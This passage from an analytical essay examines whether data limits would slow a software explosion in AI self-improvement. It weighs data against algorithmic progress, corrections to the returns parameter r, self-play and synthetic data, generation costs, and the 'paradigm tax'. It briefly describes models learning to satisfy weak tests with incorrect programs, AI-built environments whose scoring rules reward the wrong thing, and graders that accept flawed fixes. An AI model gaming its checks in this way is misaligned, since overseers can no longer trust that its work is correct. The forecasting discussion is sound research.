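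The comparison does not isolate data quality, because Qwen3's dataset was also larger. Millidge says he is relying on experience in the field and that, without detailed evidence, his case is "theoretically just vibes". He also thinks there were real algorithmic breakthroughs, especially the methods that made large-scale RL work. But he attributes part of that success to data, because RL can only reward a model that sometimes succeeds, and better earlier training produced such models.

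Ho finds the data explanation plausible because changes in model design seem too small to account for the measured gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If software efficiency improved 10-fold a year, it should have risen about a million-fold between them, but the two models are not that different algorithmically.

Ho finds the strongest evidence in synthetic data and distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute, but the 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation can make a company's existing capabilities cheaper, but as Ho notes, it doesn't raise them above those of the company's largest model. Some apparent data progress therefore comes from compute used earlier to train larger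 models.

Distillation can't be the whole explanation either. Some of the studies Ho reviewed tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data, and still found extremely fast progress.

### Better data or better use of data

The 2024 study seems to offer a way to measure the contribution of data. In its formula, the effective size of the dataset is

D_eff = D × exp(β′t)

where D is the actual number of tokens, t is the number of years since the starting date, and β′ is the rate at which each token becomes more useful. A similar formula applies to the number of parameters. Because compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the growth in effective compute is the sum of the two growth rates. Ho and his colleagues found that most of this growth came from data efficiency, meaning that models needed fewer tokens for the same performance.

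This finding could support opposite conclusions about the software loop. If models needed fewer tokens because their algorithms learned more from each one, AI researchers could continue the trend on existing data. Cunningham and colleagues rely on this interpretation when they suggest that data may not become a bottleneck. But if the tokens themselves were better, progress depended on improving the dataset. The formula doesn't separate these explanations because β′ covers both.

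The finding is also statistically weak. Ho says the confidence intervals were extremely wide, and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes led it to attribute most of the gains to parameters instead. The estimate of total progress was much more stable. The study is useful evidence that software improved quickly, but it provides little support for either side of the argument about data.

### An experiment with old and new data

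Millidge proposed testing this more directly by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same amount of compute. He expected data to explain most of the difference. Patel and Han (2026) ran a small version of this test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*.

Patel and Han combined published training recipes, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025, with public datasets from the same years. A recipe covers the architecture, the optimiser and the training settings. The oldest dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newest drew on scrapes of the whole internet, with a trained classifier selecting pages likely to improve a model. Patel and Han trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

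Better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold over the six years (1.51-fold a year), while better recipes cut it 3.7-fold (1.24-fold a year). If the two gains multiplied, the total would be 44-fold, and data would account for about 65 per cent of it on a log scale.

The measured gain from upgrading the data and the recipe together was much smaller, at 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. If Patel and Han measured each separate gain from the 2019 starting point, the share due to data depends on which upgrade comes first. Upgrading the data first gives a 12-fold gain, and the new recipe then multiplies that by only about 1.25, so data accounts for 92 per cent of the total in log terms. Upgrading the recipe first gives a 3.7-fold gain, and the new data then multiplies that by about four, so data's share is 52 per cent.

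Data probably contributes less than this to frontier pretraining. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit more from careful selection because they have little capacity to waste on bad text. A large model can learn from a broader dataset, and heavy filtering would force it to repeat the remaining text many times. Many changes to model design also do little for small models but keep large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory.

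However, the experiment left out synthetic data, expert-written material and RL environments, which are among the most important recent improvements in data. It therefore supports Millidge's claim for small pretraining runs, but provides little evidence about how much of the progress since 2024 came from data.

### Gains that grow with scale

Measured software progress can also be fast because some algorithms work better with more compute. In that case, part of the progress comes from buying chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training old and new designs at different scales.

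Researchers first removed individual improvements from a small modern language model and found that most saved little compute. They then reversed four at once, which brought the model close to the original 2017 transformer design, and it needed only 1.33 times as much compute.

They found a much larger effect when they compared the transformer, the architecture of today's language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 6.3 times the LSTM's efficiency at about 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The transformers had up to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs up to 11 million. According to Ho, the training runs used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, and those for LSTMs stayed under 10¹⁷.

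Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the trend to about 10²³ FLOP, added estimates for other improvements, and got a total gain of 21,400-fold over the LSTM. In log terms, 91 per cent of that gain came from the switch to transformers and from the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against data. The exact total deserves little confidence because the extrapolation goes five orders of magnitude beyond their largest run and six beyond their largest LSTM run. The finding that the advantage grows with scale is more convincing because they observed it directly in their experiments.

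Gains of this kind can make software appear to improve even when nobody invents anything. If a company kept the same modern design and increased its training compute at the historical rate, the design's efficiency would rise by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM but would not rise relative to an ordinary transformer. A forecaster who used the LSTM as the baseline would see rapid algorithmic progress that would end as soon as compute stopped growing.

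Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP from 2017 to 2025, efficiency would have grown 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. Most of that smaller gain would have come from the switch to transformers. This slowdown is close to the halving of progress that Davidson thinks could prevent a software explosion.

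The same notes give a reason why a software explosion might produce more improvements than the past record suggests. If more compute makes new kinds of algorithm useful, AIs that start with far more chips than today's companies could find improvements that would not have helped earlier researchers. Past progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP may then be a poor guide to progress at 10²⁷ FLOP or more.

### Whether a compute limit is also a data limit

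Gundlach and colleagues used more data as well as more compute in their larger runs. At 20 tokens per parameter, going from 10¹⁵ to 10²³ FLOP increases the dataset from about 58 million to 580 billion tokens. The transformer's advantage may therefore come partly from making better use of extra text.

This would make little difference during a software explosion, because companies with a fixed stock of chips would lose the gains from scale no matter how much text they had.

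If companies kept adding chips but couldn't get the extra text that larger training runs need, an algorithm that works better at scale might deliver only part of its expected gain. Scale-dependence therefore makes a data wall more important for timelines, because companies are still scaling up, and for a takeoff that lasts long enough for them to build many more chips.

The answer also depends on how researchers measure progress. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss, and accounted for all but a factor of about 3 of the gain that the 2024 study found. They suggested that data selection, better ways of dividing text into tokens or many small innovations could explain the remainder. These results don't show that better data contributed at most threefold. Alex Fogelson, a co-author, has since explained that the team doesn't claim that data must fill the gap, or that their results explain improvements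 in capability more broadly.

A dataset full of worked mathematics could greatly improve a model's mathematics while barely changing its loss on ordinary web text. The benchmarks in Patel and Han's experiment could detect gains of this kind. Scale can therefore explain most progress in loss even if data explains most progress in useful skills. The two shares don't have to add up to 100 per cent because they are shares of different kinds of progress.

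Ho thinks both explanations are important. He notes that capabilities recently improved during a year when training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains from scale.

### Data as an input with its own budget

If data is a separate source of progress, forecasters could include spending on it as an input to AI research, alongside staff and compute. They could then ask what happens if AI labour grows rapidly but the supply of outside data does not.

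Public figures for spending on data are rough. Millidge put the annual revenue of the data suppliers Scale AI and Surge AI at around $1 billion each in 2025, mostly from large AI companies. He guessed that data spending might be growing three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as spending on compute, but said he lacked the evidence to claim this.

By Transformer's figures, companies spend roughly ten times as much on compute as on outside data. Suppose purchased data makes up a tenth of research inputs, and companies divide their budgets sensibly, so each input contributes to progress roughly in proportion to its cost. If data purchases stopped growing while the other inputs kept growing, r would fall by only about a tenth, from 1.2 to 1.08 or from 1.9 to 1.71.

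This is a much smaller correction than one might expect from Patel and Han's results, most likely because companies do much of the work of improving data themselves. When an engineer designs a better filter and tests it by training models, the cost is counted under staff and compute, and the web pages being filtered were mostly free. Better data can therefore account for a large share of progress even if only a small share of spending goes to data sellers.

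Millidge instead takes the spending as a sign that models are not close to human-level learning. If they were, he thinks, companies would not need experts to demonstrate so many tasks in such detail. This made him expect AGI slightly later. He also doubts that covering every human skill in this way would suddenly produce superintelligence.

### Correcting r for outside data

The size of the correction to r depends on how much past progress came from outside data, meaning data improvements that AI researchers inside the company could not have produced. If this share is s in log terms, and outside data stops improving during the software loop, the corrected value is

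r × (1 − s)

The table applies this to values of r from 1.2 to 1.9, a range that includes the central estimates for computer vision and language models.

| Share of past progress from outside data | Corrected value if r was 1.2 | Corrected value if r was 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| 30 per cent | 0.84 | 1.33 |
| 50 per cent | 0.60 | 0.95 |

If 50 per cent of past software progress came from outside data, the loop slows down across the whole range of estimates for r. If 30 per cent did, the result depends on the original estimate. An r of 1.2 falls to the threshold of 1 if 17 per cent of progress came from outside data, and an r of 1.9 falls to it at 47 per cent.

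A higher rate of software progress could cancel the correction. The calculation based on OpenAI's spending and staff gave an r of 0.96, assuming that software efficiency tripled each year. At Ho's preferred rate of 10-fold a year, r would be 2.0, and subtracting half of that progress as the contribution of outside data would lower it to 1.0. However, Ho is unsure whether progress was that fast before the recent growth in post-training (the training a model gets after pretraining, including RL). If progress sped up only recently, comparing the recent rate with the average growth of inputs over a longer period would overstate r.

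In Patel and Han's experiment, which held the dataset and the amount of compute fixed, new recipes improved efficiency by only 1.24-fold a year. If that were the true rate instead of threefold, an r of 1.89 would fall to 0.37. The 1.24-fold figure is probably too low, because the experiment used small models and published recipes, and left out RL and improvements that make models cheaper to run.

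Halving r for gains from scale and then again for data would count some progress twice, because advances such as the Chinchilla rule required more compute and more data together. Forecasters also can't combine a correction based on loss with one based on benchmarks as if both described the same progress. Ho weighed faster progress against the evidence on scale and concluded that a software explosion was less likely than he had thought, but still possible. He was mainly worried about compute, and thought gains from data might be easier to continue, perhaps through better RL environments.

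### Which improvements AI could make

Forecasters should remove progress due to better data from r only if those data improvements would stop during the software loop. If AIs can improve data as well as algorithms, their work on data is part of the loop, and that share of progress belongs in r.

Much of the progress that Patel and Han measured seems to have come from better processing of existing text. Most of their datasets are different selections from the same web archive, Common Crawl. Researchers improved the newer ones by extracting text more cleanly, choosing pages more carefully and testing the results. Patel and Han credit Ryan Greenblatt with observing that automated researchers could do this kind of work by training models on different versions of a dataset and comparing the models. Progress in data might then accelerate along with progress in algorithms.

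Other data improvements came from outside the company, whose engineers can filter web text but did not write it. An investment banker's demonstration contains skills that an AI researcher may not have. Human AI researchers would have had to buy it, and AIs would too unless they could produce a substitute. That becomes harder when they need data better than any human expert could provide.

Suppose that two thirds of past progress came from better data, but only a quarter of that share depended on outside material. Then r should be reduced by one sixth, which lowers an r of 1.9 to about 1.6 and an r of 1.2 to 1.0. A software explosion could therefore still be possible even if Millidge is right that most algorithmic progress was really data progress.

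Nobody has measured how much of the gains came from outside material and how much from the company's own work, and the past split might not last. Patel and Han warn that filtering draws on a finite stock, so the gains from it will eventually run out. Large models may reach that point sooner. The Forethought notes cite a study that found filtering helps less as compute increases, until training on all the text works best.

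A company usually has to train a model with a new data filter or RL environment to find out whether it helps, so a shortage of chips for experiments would slow work on both data and algorithms.

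## Replacing human data with AI-made data and extra computation

Expert demonstrations stop helping once a company's AIs outperform the experts. In the Forethought essay, Davidson calls this limit the human-quality ceiling and defines it as the best data a company could easily get from human expertise or from things people have built. The ceiling is above a good student's solution to a research problem but below a solution that no living expert could have produced.

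Most past improvements in data only brought its quality closer to the ceiling set by the best human work. Filtering removes pages that are far below that ceiling. Paying experts adds material near it. For example, OpenAI reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models for its AIs to learn from. Many RL environments require a model to rebuild a program that people wrote, which mainly teaches it to match existing software. Davidson argues that no human data above the ceiling is left to extract, so someone has to construct better data.

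He admits that the concept is vague. The ceiling applies to data and does not strictly limit the model, because a model trained on the best work of many specialists could combine skills that no single person has. People can also already make data above the ceiling by setting problems whose answers they can check, even if they couldn't solve the problems themselves.

### How to construct better data

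The simplest method is to train a model on only those of its attempts that pass a check. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in a thousand attempts but can't reliably identify it. A proof checker can, and training on the attempts that pass makes success more likely next time. The checker supplies the new information. The method fails if the model never succeeds, because there is nothing to train on, or if the check has a loophole. For example, an incorrect program can pass a weak set of tests, and training on it teaches the model to satisfy the tests.

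A company can also let a model think for much longer than usual, then train the next model to give the improved answer directly. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned in roughly this way. It found better moves than its neural network's first guesses by searching through possible continuations, then trained the network on the results. This improved the network's guesses, which made the next search better. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, suggests that language models could improve their own training data by a similar process.

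Longer thinking draws out the consequences of what a model has already learned. It can't reveal the result of an experiment nobody has run, and a mistake in a long chain of reasoning can end up in the next model trained on it. AlphaZero had a safeguard against such mistakes because the rules of the game determine who won. Genewein and colleagues note that repeatedly training a model on its own unfiltered output tends to stop helping and can make the model worse.

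A third method is to have AIs build RL environments. The new information then comes from how the environment responds to the model's actions. If the task is to make a program run faster, a computer can time each attempt, and the fastest version may be faster than any that people have written. But an AI that builds an environment can make the task too easy, impossible or irrelevant to real work, or write a scoring rule that rewards the wrong thing.

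### Models that set their own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a language model write programming puzzles and learn by solving them. In each puzzle, the model has to work out a program, its input or its output from the other two. Python runs every proposed program, discards those that crash or give inconsistent results, and supplies the correct answers. The model earns nothing for proposing a puzzle it always or never solves. Otherwise its reward is one minus its success rate, so a puzzle it solves a quarter of the time earns 0.75.

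The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. They then tested the models on human-written coding and mathematics problems.

| Base model | Average score before (%) | Average score after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Coder | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B Coder | 40.1 | 53.3 |

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the best comparable model further trained on human-written problems, which scored 48.6. Its advantage came from coding, while the other model was ahead on mathematics, 41.6 to 39.1. The two models had started from different versions of Qwen2.5.

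The "zero" in the title refers only to this last stage of training. The base models had already been trained on enormous, largely human-made datasets, and that earlier training seems to have mattered a great deal. Llama gained about 3 points while a slightly smaller Qwen model gained 10, although both received the same kind of feedback from Python. The experiment therefore shows that a model trained on human data can improve at checkable tasks without more of it, but not that a model could reach that starting point without human data.

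The improvement is also hard to sustain. According to *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), Absolute Zero and three similar methods improve quickly at first but then become unstable, because the proposed tasks drift towards being trivial or unsolvable. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) compared seven combinations of rewards and filtering on each of two simple programming tasks. Whatever the reward design, performance collapsed irreversibly without a filter on which tasks entered the training data.

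Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, kept a similar process going for about 200 rounds. They worked in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Their 7-billion-parameter base model had already had extensive RL training on Lean proofs. They wanted it to solve as many as possible of 3,323 problems, from school to undergraduate mathematics.

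One copy of the model wrote an easier problem related to each unsolved one, and a second copy tried to prove both. A third copy, the Guide, scored the new problems for relevance and clarity. When the researchers removed the Guide, the new problems became long and convoluted and no longer helped with the original ones. More than 80 per cent had conclusions that joined alternatives with "or".

With the Guide, the model overtook the estimated limit of ordinary RL in fewer than 80 rounds, and its own estimated limit was 7 per cent higher. It eventually solved more of the problems than a related model with 671 billion parameters did with four attempts at each. However, the small model had been trained on these same problems, with about 1,900 attempts at each. The result shows that a lot of computation can replace a much larger model on a fixed set of problems, but not that the small model became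 better at mathematics in general.

The target problems, which determined what the AI practiced for, still came from human mathematics, and the researchers wrote the Guide's instructions after reading many generated problems and noting their flaws. They also used two OpenAI models, one to remove faulty problems and one to write examples of well-formatted scores. *CompassPlay* (2026) similarly steers self-play in coding with a fixed outside set of problems and solutions. It rewards a new task if training on it would change the model in much the same direction as training on that set.

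There is less evidence about longer tasks. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) trained a model to propose long tasks divided into subtasks, and the share that passed an automatic filter rose from about 45 to 80 per cent. The filter requires a clear description and a checklist with no repeated items, and rejects tasks that mention applications or objects the model had not come across while exploring. Passing it shows that a task is well formed, a much smaller achievement than building an environment that teaches a new research skill.

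### Why AI research is a good subject for these methods

Many AI research tasks have something like Lean's checker, because a company can test a change by measuring whether a program runs faster or a training method produces a model with lower loss. A person doesn't have to supply the answer. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems working by themselves have already found better solutions than human experts to one AI safety research problem. Genewein and colleagues cite AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, which found faster algorithms for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), the operation that takes up most of a language model's computing time.

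Each measured result can become training data. If an AI tries a hundred changes to a training program and three help, the company has a record of which ideas worked and which failed. This record could be better than the data humans can produce, since nobody needs to have known the answers in advance.

Research judgement is harder to teach in this way because the check can take a great deal of compute. The small training runs in Patel and Han's study of old and new data used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. With the compute that went into Llama 4 Behemoth, a company could do about 5 million runs of that size and create a huge dataset showing which ideas work in small models. The same compute would cover only 5,200 runs at 10²² FLOP or 52 at 10²⁴, so a dataset about what works at the largest scale would be tiny.

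Small runs can sometimes predict the results of large ones. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used small runs to predict the loss of a run that needed 33 times as much compute, with an error of 1.1 per cent. But their largest run was about 5,000 times smaller than Behemoth's. Loss also changes smoothly with scale, which makes it easier to predict than whether a new research direction will succeed.

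Some decisions have no numerical score. A company could ask an AI to judge whether a proposed project is worth a year's work, but *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the judge's competence limits how accurate its rewards can be. Genewein and colleagues call the wider difficulty the evaluation problem. AI systems that exceed people need feedback that stays accurate above the human level, and nobody yet knows how to supply it quickly for general intelligence.

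A company could make some progress without running new experiments by scoring a model's predictions about past projects in its archive. But the archive only covers ideas people chose to try, so it would be less useful for judging unfamiliar methods that AIs invented.

### Learning more from the same text

Extra computation can also compensate for a shortage of ordinary text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how to train the best possible model on a fixed dataset if compute were unlimited. Most of their experiments used only 200 million tokens of web text. With standard settings, the models overfitted, as models did in other experiments on repeated text.

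They increased weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small and so discourages memorisation, to about 30 times its usual value. They also trained several models on the same text and averaged their predictions. The models differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data, but each may learn patterns that the others miss.

A single model with 1.4 billion parameters and the new settings did as well as the standard method would with 2.09 times as much text. Five such models combined did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size raises the figure to 5.17 times. The advantage seemed to persist in tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens, but some recent datasets have 30 trillion, nearly 20,000 times as many.

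Training this way took a lot of compute. By the formula C = 6ND, the usual compute-optimal run on 200 million tokens trains a model with 10 million parameters and takes 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The single large model was 140 times that size and made 8 passes over the text, so it used about 1,100 times as much compute. Kim and colleagues generally doubled the number of passes for groups of models, so five models making 16 passes each would use about 11,000 times as much compute as the compute-optimal run. The standard method in their comparison also used large models and repeated text, so the increase over that method was far smaller, probably a factor of some tens.

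No company could multiply the compute of a frontier training run by a thousand during a software explosion. The method is more realistic for small, specialised datasets. Kim and colleagues further trained an existing 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematics. A group of eight models trained this way averaged 40.6 per cent on three tests, compared with 39.2 per cent for one model trained on 73 billion tokens. If each of the eight made three passes over the 4 billion tokens, they would process 96 billion tokens in total, so replacing most of the data might have needed only about a third more training compute.

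That comparison somewhat favours the method because the model trained on 73 billion tokens kept its original settings. Better settings and repetition alone had raised the score of the model trained on the small dataset from 30.6 to 35.8 per cent, and better settings might have helped the model trained on the larger dataset too.

A group of models also takes more computation to run, because every member has to process each request. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues had a group of eight generate text and trained one small model on a mixture of that text and the original. The small model kept 83 per cent of the group's improvement. Even a single model could improve a new model of the same size in this way. None of these models had any new facts, so the benefit came from learning more thoroughly what was already in the text.

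Later researchers have looked for ways to do this with less computation or better results. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) vary the training task on each pass by hiding some words, reversing the order of the text or having the model predict a word further ahead. They aim to keep training useful for hundreds of passes. Each pass still takes as much computation as training on new text of the same length.

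Roberts and colleagues had a model rewrite web pages as tutorials, tables, mathematical explanations or lists of questions and answers. In one set of experiments, they limited the original text to 5 billion tokens. They trained a model on that text, had it rewrite the pages, and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the original pages and the rewrites. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the new model beat the best one trained on the original text alone.

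In another set, the rewriter was an outside model trained with about ten times as much compute as the largest new model. The new model still predicted text better than the rewriter on 10 of 16 collections, so the rewriter's ability did not set a firm limit on the new model's. For general web text, the best mixture for the largest new model was 32 per cent rewrites. For mathematics and code it was 100 per cent, probably because the rewriter had learned from good mathematics and code that the original web pages lacked. Some of the apparent value of AI-made data therefore came from human data that had reached the new model indirectly.

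### What AI-made data costs

Roberts and colleagues count the compute spent on making synthetic data, which most studies of such data leave out. Training on a token takes about 6 FLOP per parameter. Processing a source token takes 2, and generating a new one takes another 2. If the model that rewrites the text is as large as the one being trained, making a rewritten token and training on it once takes 10 FLOP per parameter instead of 6.

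The cost rises much further if the model has to generate long reasoning or the company discards most of its attempts. The last two rows of this table repeat the calculation for a model that generates 10 or 100 tokens for each one the company keeps.

| Source of the training token | FLOP per parameter to make it | FLOP per parameter to train on it | Total relative to human text |
|---|---|---|---|
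| Existing human text | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Rewrite of an existing page | 4 | 6 | 1.7 |
| 10 tokens generated per token kept | 20 | 6 | 4.3 |
| 100 tokens generated per token kept | 200 | 6 | 34 |

Long reasoning probably takes more chip time than the table suggests. Chips generate text efficiently when they can process many short requests at once, but with very long requests they spend more of their time moving data in and out of memory.

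Whether a company has enough computing power to do this depends on how much data it needs. Chan and colleagues estimate that a day's research takes 500,000 tokens and that OpenAI's chips could generate 10¹³ tokens a day. On these estimates, a million records of a day's research would contain 5 × 10¹¹ tokens, and making them would occupy all the chips for only five days, even if the model generated 100 tokens for each token kept. At the same ratio, a new pretraining dataset of 30 trillion tokens would take 300 days.

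These estimates are rough, and the five days exclude any experiments that the researchers in those records would have run. Still, it looks feasible to generate specialised data for AI research, but not to replace most of the web with carefully reasoned text.

In a software loop the stock of chips is roughly fixed, so chips used to generate data can't be used for experiments, training or running AI researchers. Transformer reports that about 20 per cent of computing power goes to generating data, but this figure is second-hand and uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list the split of research spending as one of the biggest unknowns that the companies could clear up.

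If the 20 per cent figure is right, 80 per cent of the chips are left for everything else. If passing the human-quality ceiling doubled the compute needed for each useful piece of data, and the company wanted the same amount of data as before, making data would take 40 per cent of the chips and everything else would have to shrink by a quarter. Ho and Whitfill gave compute a weight of two thirds when they estimated r. With that weight, research effort would fall by about 17 per cent. If the compute needed for each useful piece of data quadrupled instead, making data would take 80 per cent of the chips, and research effort would fall by about 60 per cent.

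In practice, a company would respond to higher costs by making less data or looking for cheaper methods. If better software cut the computation needed to run AIs by two-thirds, the same chips could also generate three times as many attempts. Some data would cost nothing extra, because AI researchers produce code, experimental results and records of their reasoning as they work. Genewein and colleagues regard such by-products as a form of recursive improvement in their own right, since an AI that can reuse a result doesn't have to repeat the thinking behind it.

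A data shortage becomes a compute shortage when a company can get the data it lacks by running more chips. This requires a reliable way to check answers and a model that sometimes succeeds. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts needs ten times as much compute per correct solution as one that succeeds once in a hundred. If the model never succeeds, more compute won't help until the company finds easier tasks that lead up to the hard one, as Bailey and colleagues did. If nobody can check the answers, the company can't tell which ones to keep, however many it generates.

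Genewein and colleagues conclude that running out of data may cause friction but need not be a fundamental barrier, because companies could produce more data as compute grows. During a software explosion, however, the number of chips stays about the same, so only more efficient software can increase the supply of attempts, simulations and experiments.

Forecasters should avoid double-counting the compute used to make data. Companies were already using some of their chips for this during the years from which forecasters estimate r, so those estimates partly reflect it. Only an increase in the share of compute used to make data would require a further correction.

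## Whether the remaining slowdowns stop progress from accelerating

As AIs take over AI research, human data helps them less for two reasons. Experts can't demonstrate work that is better than humans can produce, and there are no textbooks on methods that AIs have just invented. Davidson expects both problems to slow the software loop, but he doesn't expect either to stop it from accelerating, because he thinks they make every step harder by about the same amount.

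### The paradigm tax

The paradigm tax is the capability AI loses when it adopts techniques that no body of human writing explains. In the Forethought essay, Davidson begins his argument for it with how AI is likely to reach parity. AIs will still need far more examples than people do, but they will have millions of posts about today's methods, billions of lines of code in today's programming languages, and many RL environments that engineers built over years from real software.

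This material becomes less useful as the AIs make discoveries. Davidson expects them to invent techniques as important as mixture of experts (in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token), and probably some as important as the transformer. They may also create better programming languages and new ways of organising research, which would make the old code and RL environments less relevant. A completely new paradigm might not appear in the training data at all.

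AIs that match human researchers on methods humans developed could therefore do worse than those researchers on methods the AIs invent themselves. Suppose a company's AIs invent an architecture that halves the cost of training. They have read about thousands of failed transformer runs but hardly any failed runs with the new architecture, so they might take three times as long to work out why a run went wrong.

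Davidson argues that if AIs wrote a few papers about each discovery and added them to the next model's training data, that would not be enough for the model to master it. Today's models learned the transformer from a huge number of tutorials, forum answers and programs that used it in different settings, rather than from the original paper. The first write-ups might also be poor, and Davidson points out that physicists understand general relativity far better today than Einstein did in 1917.

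The AIs could instead write a large and varied collection of examples, though Davidson notes that models often learn less well from AI-written data than from human data. On the earlier rough estimate, generating a million records of a day's research would occupy all of OpenAI's chips for about five days, not counting the experiments in those records. A company could do that for a few major inventions a year, but not for one every week unless generating the examples took much less compute.

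Companies could also develop training algorithms that need fewer examples, or improve in-context learning, in which a model learns from its prompt without changing its parameters. Davidson thinks there are many promising ways to make progress on these problems. A company could avoid the tax by rejecting a new technique, but he notes that rejecting promising techniques also slows progress.

### The equal-handicap argument

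Davidson mainly infers that slowing every step by the same proportion makes each step longer but doesn't change whether each step is shorter than the last. In his example, AI would take 4 months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. If data problems made everything take 50 per cent longer, the steps would last 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second would still take a quarter as long as the first.

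Suppose that, without data problems, successive steps would take 12 months, 9 months, 6.75 months and so on, each a quarter shorter than the last. Even infinitely many steps would take only 48 months, though in reality software would reach its limits first. If data problems made every step take 50 per cent longer, the total would rise to 72 months, but each step would still be a quarter shorter than the last.

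The conclusion can change if the handicap grows. In this table, the handicap is the factor by which data problems lengthen a step.

| Handicap | Length of the first five steps (months) | Total for all steps (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1, 3.8 | 48 |
| 1.5 at every step | 18, 13.5, 10.1, 7.6, 5.7 | 72 |
| Starts at 1.5 and grows 1.2-fold per step | 18, 16.2, 14.6, 13.1, 11.8 | 180 |
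| Starts at 1.5 and grows 1.4-fold per step | 18, 18.9, 19.8, 20.8, 21.9 | no limit |

Progress keeps accelerating only if growth per step stays below about 1.33-fold. With 1.2-fold growth, each step is still shorter than the last, but by only 10 per cent. With 1.4-fold growth, each step is 5 per cent longer than the last, so acceleration ends.

That threshold depends on how quickly the steps would have shrunk without data problems. If each step is a doubling of software efficiency, steps that shrink by a quarter correspond to an r of about 1.7. If r is only 1.2, the steps shrink by about 11 per cent, and a handicap that grows by 12 per cent per step is enough to end acceleration. If r is below 1, progress would not accelerate in any case. The equal-handicap argument is therefore safest if the loop would have accelerated strongly without data problems.

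Davidson says he would be surprised if data problems made a software explosion take more than twice as long, but he gives no calculation for this judgement. It is a much stronger claim than that progress would keep accelerating. If the handicap grows 1.2-fold per step, progress accelerates throughout but takes almost four times as long. A handicap that starts at 1.5 can grow by only about 8 per cent per step before the total time doubles.

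He has some evidence that the human-quality ceiling will not matter much. Data has been getting closer to the ceiling in many areas, and if software progress in those areas has not slowed, the effect of passing the ceiling is probably small. There is no similar evidence about the paradigm tax, because people have written extensively about every major technique that today's models use.

Progress could also slow briefly when the handicap begins. If AIs take the first step with familiar methods, it lasts 12 months. If the full 50 per cent handicap starts with the next step, that step lasts 13.5 months instead of 9, and someone watching at the time could easily conclude that the explosion had failed. Progress then speeds up again, and all the steps together take 66 months.

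Davidson also describes how passing the ceiling could make progress faster than forecasters expect. If data quality has been getting harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling, past trends already include a small slowdown every year. Above the ceiling, those yearly slowdowns would end, so r would be higher than the trends suggest. But he thinks a sudden, one-time slowdown is more likely, because extracting good data from people is so different from constructing it.

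### Slower research or weaker feedback

The equal-handicap argument assumes that the paradigm tax slows research by a fixed proportion. The tax could instead reduce how much each improvement helps with the next one, which would be more serious even if the reduction were the same size each time.

Suppose each step doubles the AIs' research capacity but requires 1.5 times as much research as the step before. Each step then takes 1.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75 times as long as the previous one. If the AIs always work at two thirds of their normal productivity, every step takes 50 per cent longer, but the ratio between successive steps stays at 0.75. If instead the AIs use new methods so poorly that each step multiplies their capacity by only 1.4, each step takes 1.5 ÷ 1.4, or 1.07 times as long as the previous one. This loss compounds. After one step the AIs have 30 per cent less capacity than if it had doubled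 each time, and after two steps they have 51 per cent less.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, makes the same distinction in a mathematical model. Progress amplifies itself when

R = χa / σ

is greater than 1. Here a is how strongly better AI raises research productivity, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment to benefit the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. The condition closely resembles the one that Cunningham and colleagues derived. The basic productivity of research does not appear in it, so a uniform slowdown leaves R unchanged. A lower χ reduces R and can bring it below 1.

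Whether the paradigm tax stays constant or grows depends on whether new inventions replace old ones or add to them. If each new architecture replaces the last, the AIs are bad at only one unfamiliar architecture at a time, and the handicap stays about constant. If they have to use a new architecture with a new optimiser in a new programming language, the losses can accumulate. But the AIs will also get better at using their earlier inventions with experience, so the handicap grows only if they invent methods faster than they learn to use them, which becomes more likely as research speeds up.

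### What could make the handicap grow

Checking could get harder as AIs do more complex work. Some checks will remain easy, since a computer can time a program no matter who wrote it, but others are already unreliable. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software. If this share rose as the work became more complex, companies would have to spend more on checking or train their models on more mistakes.

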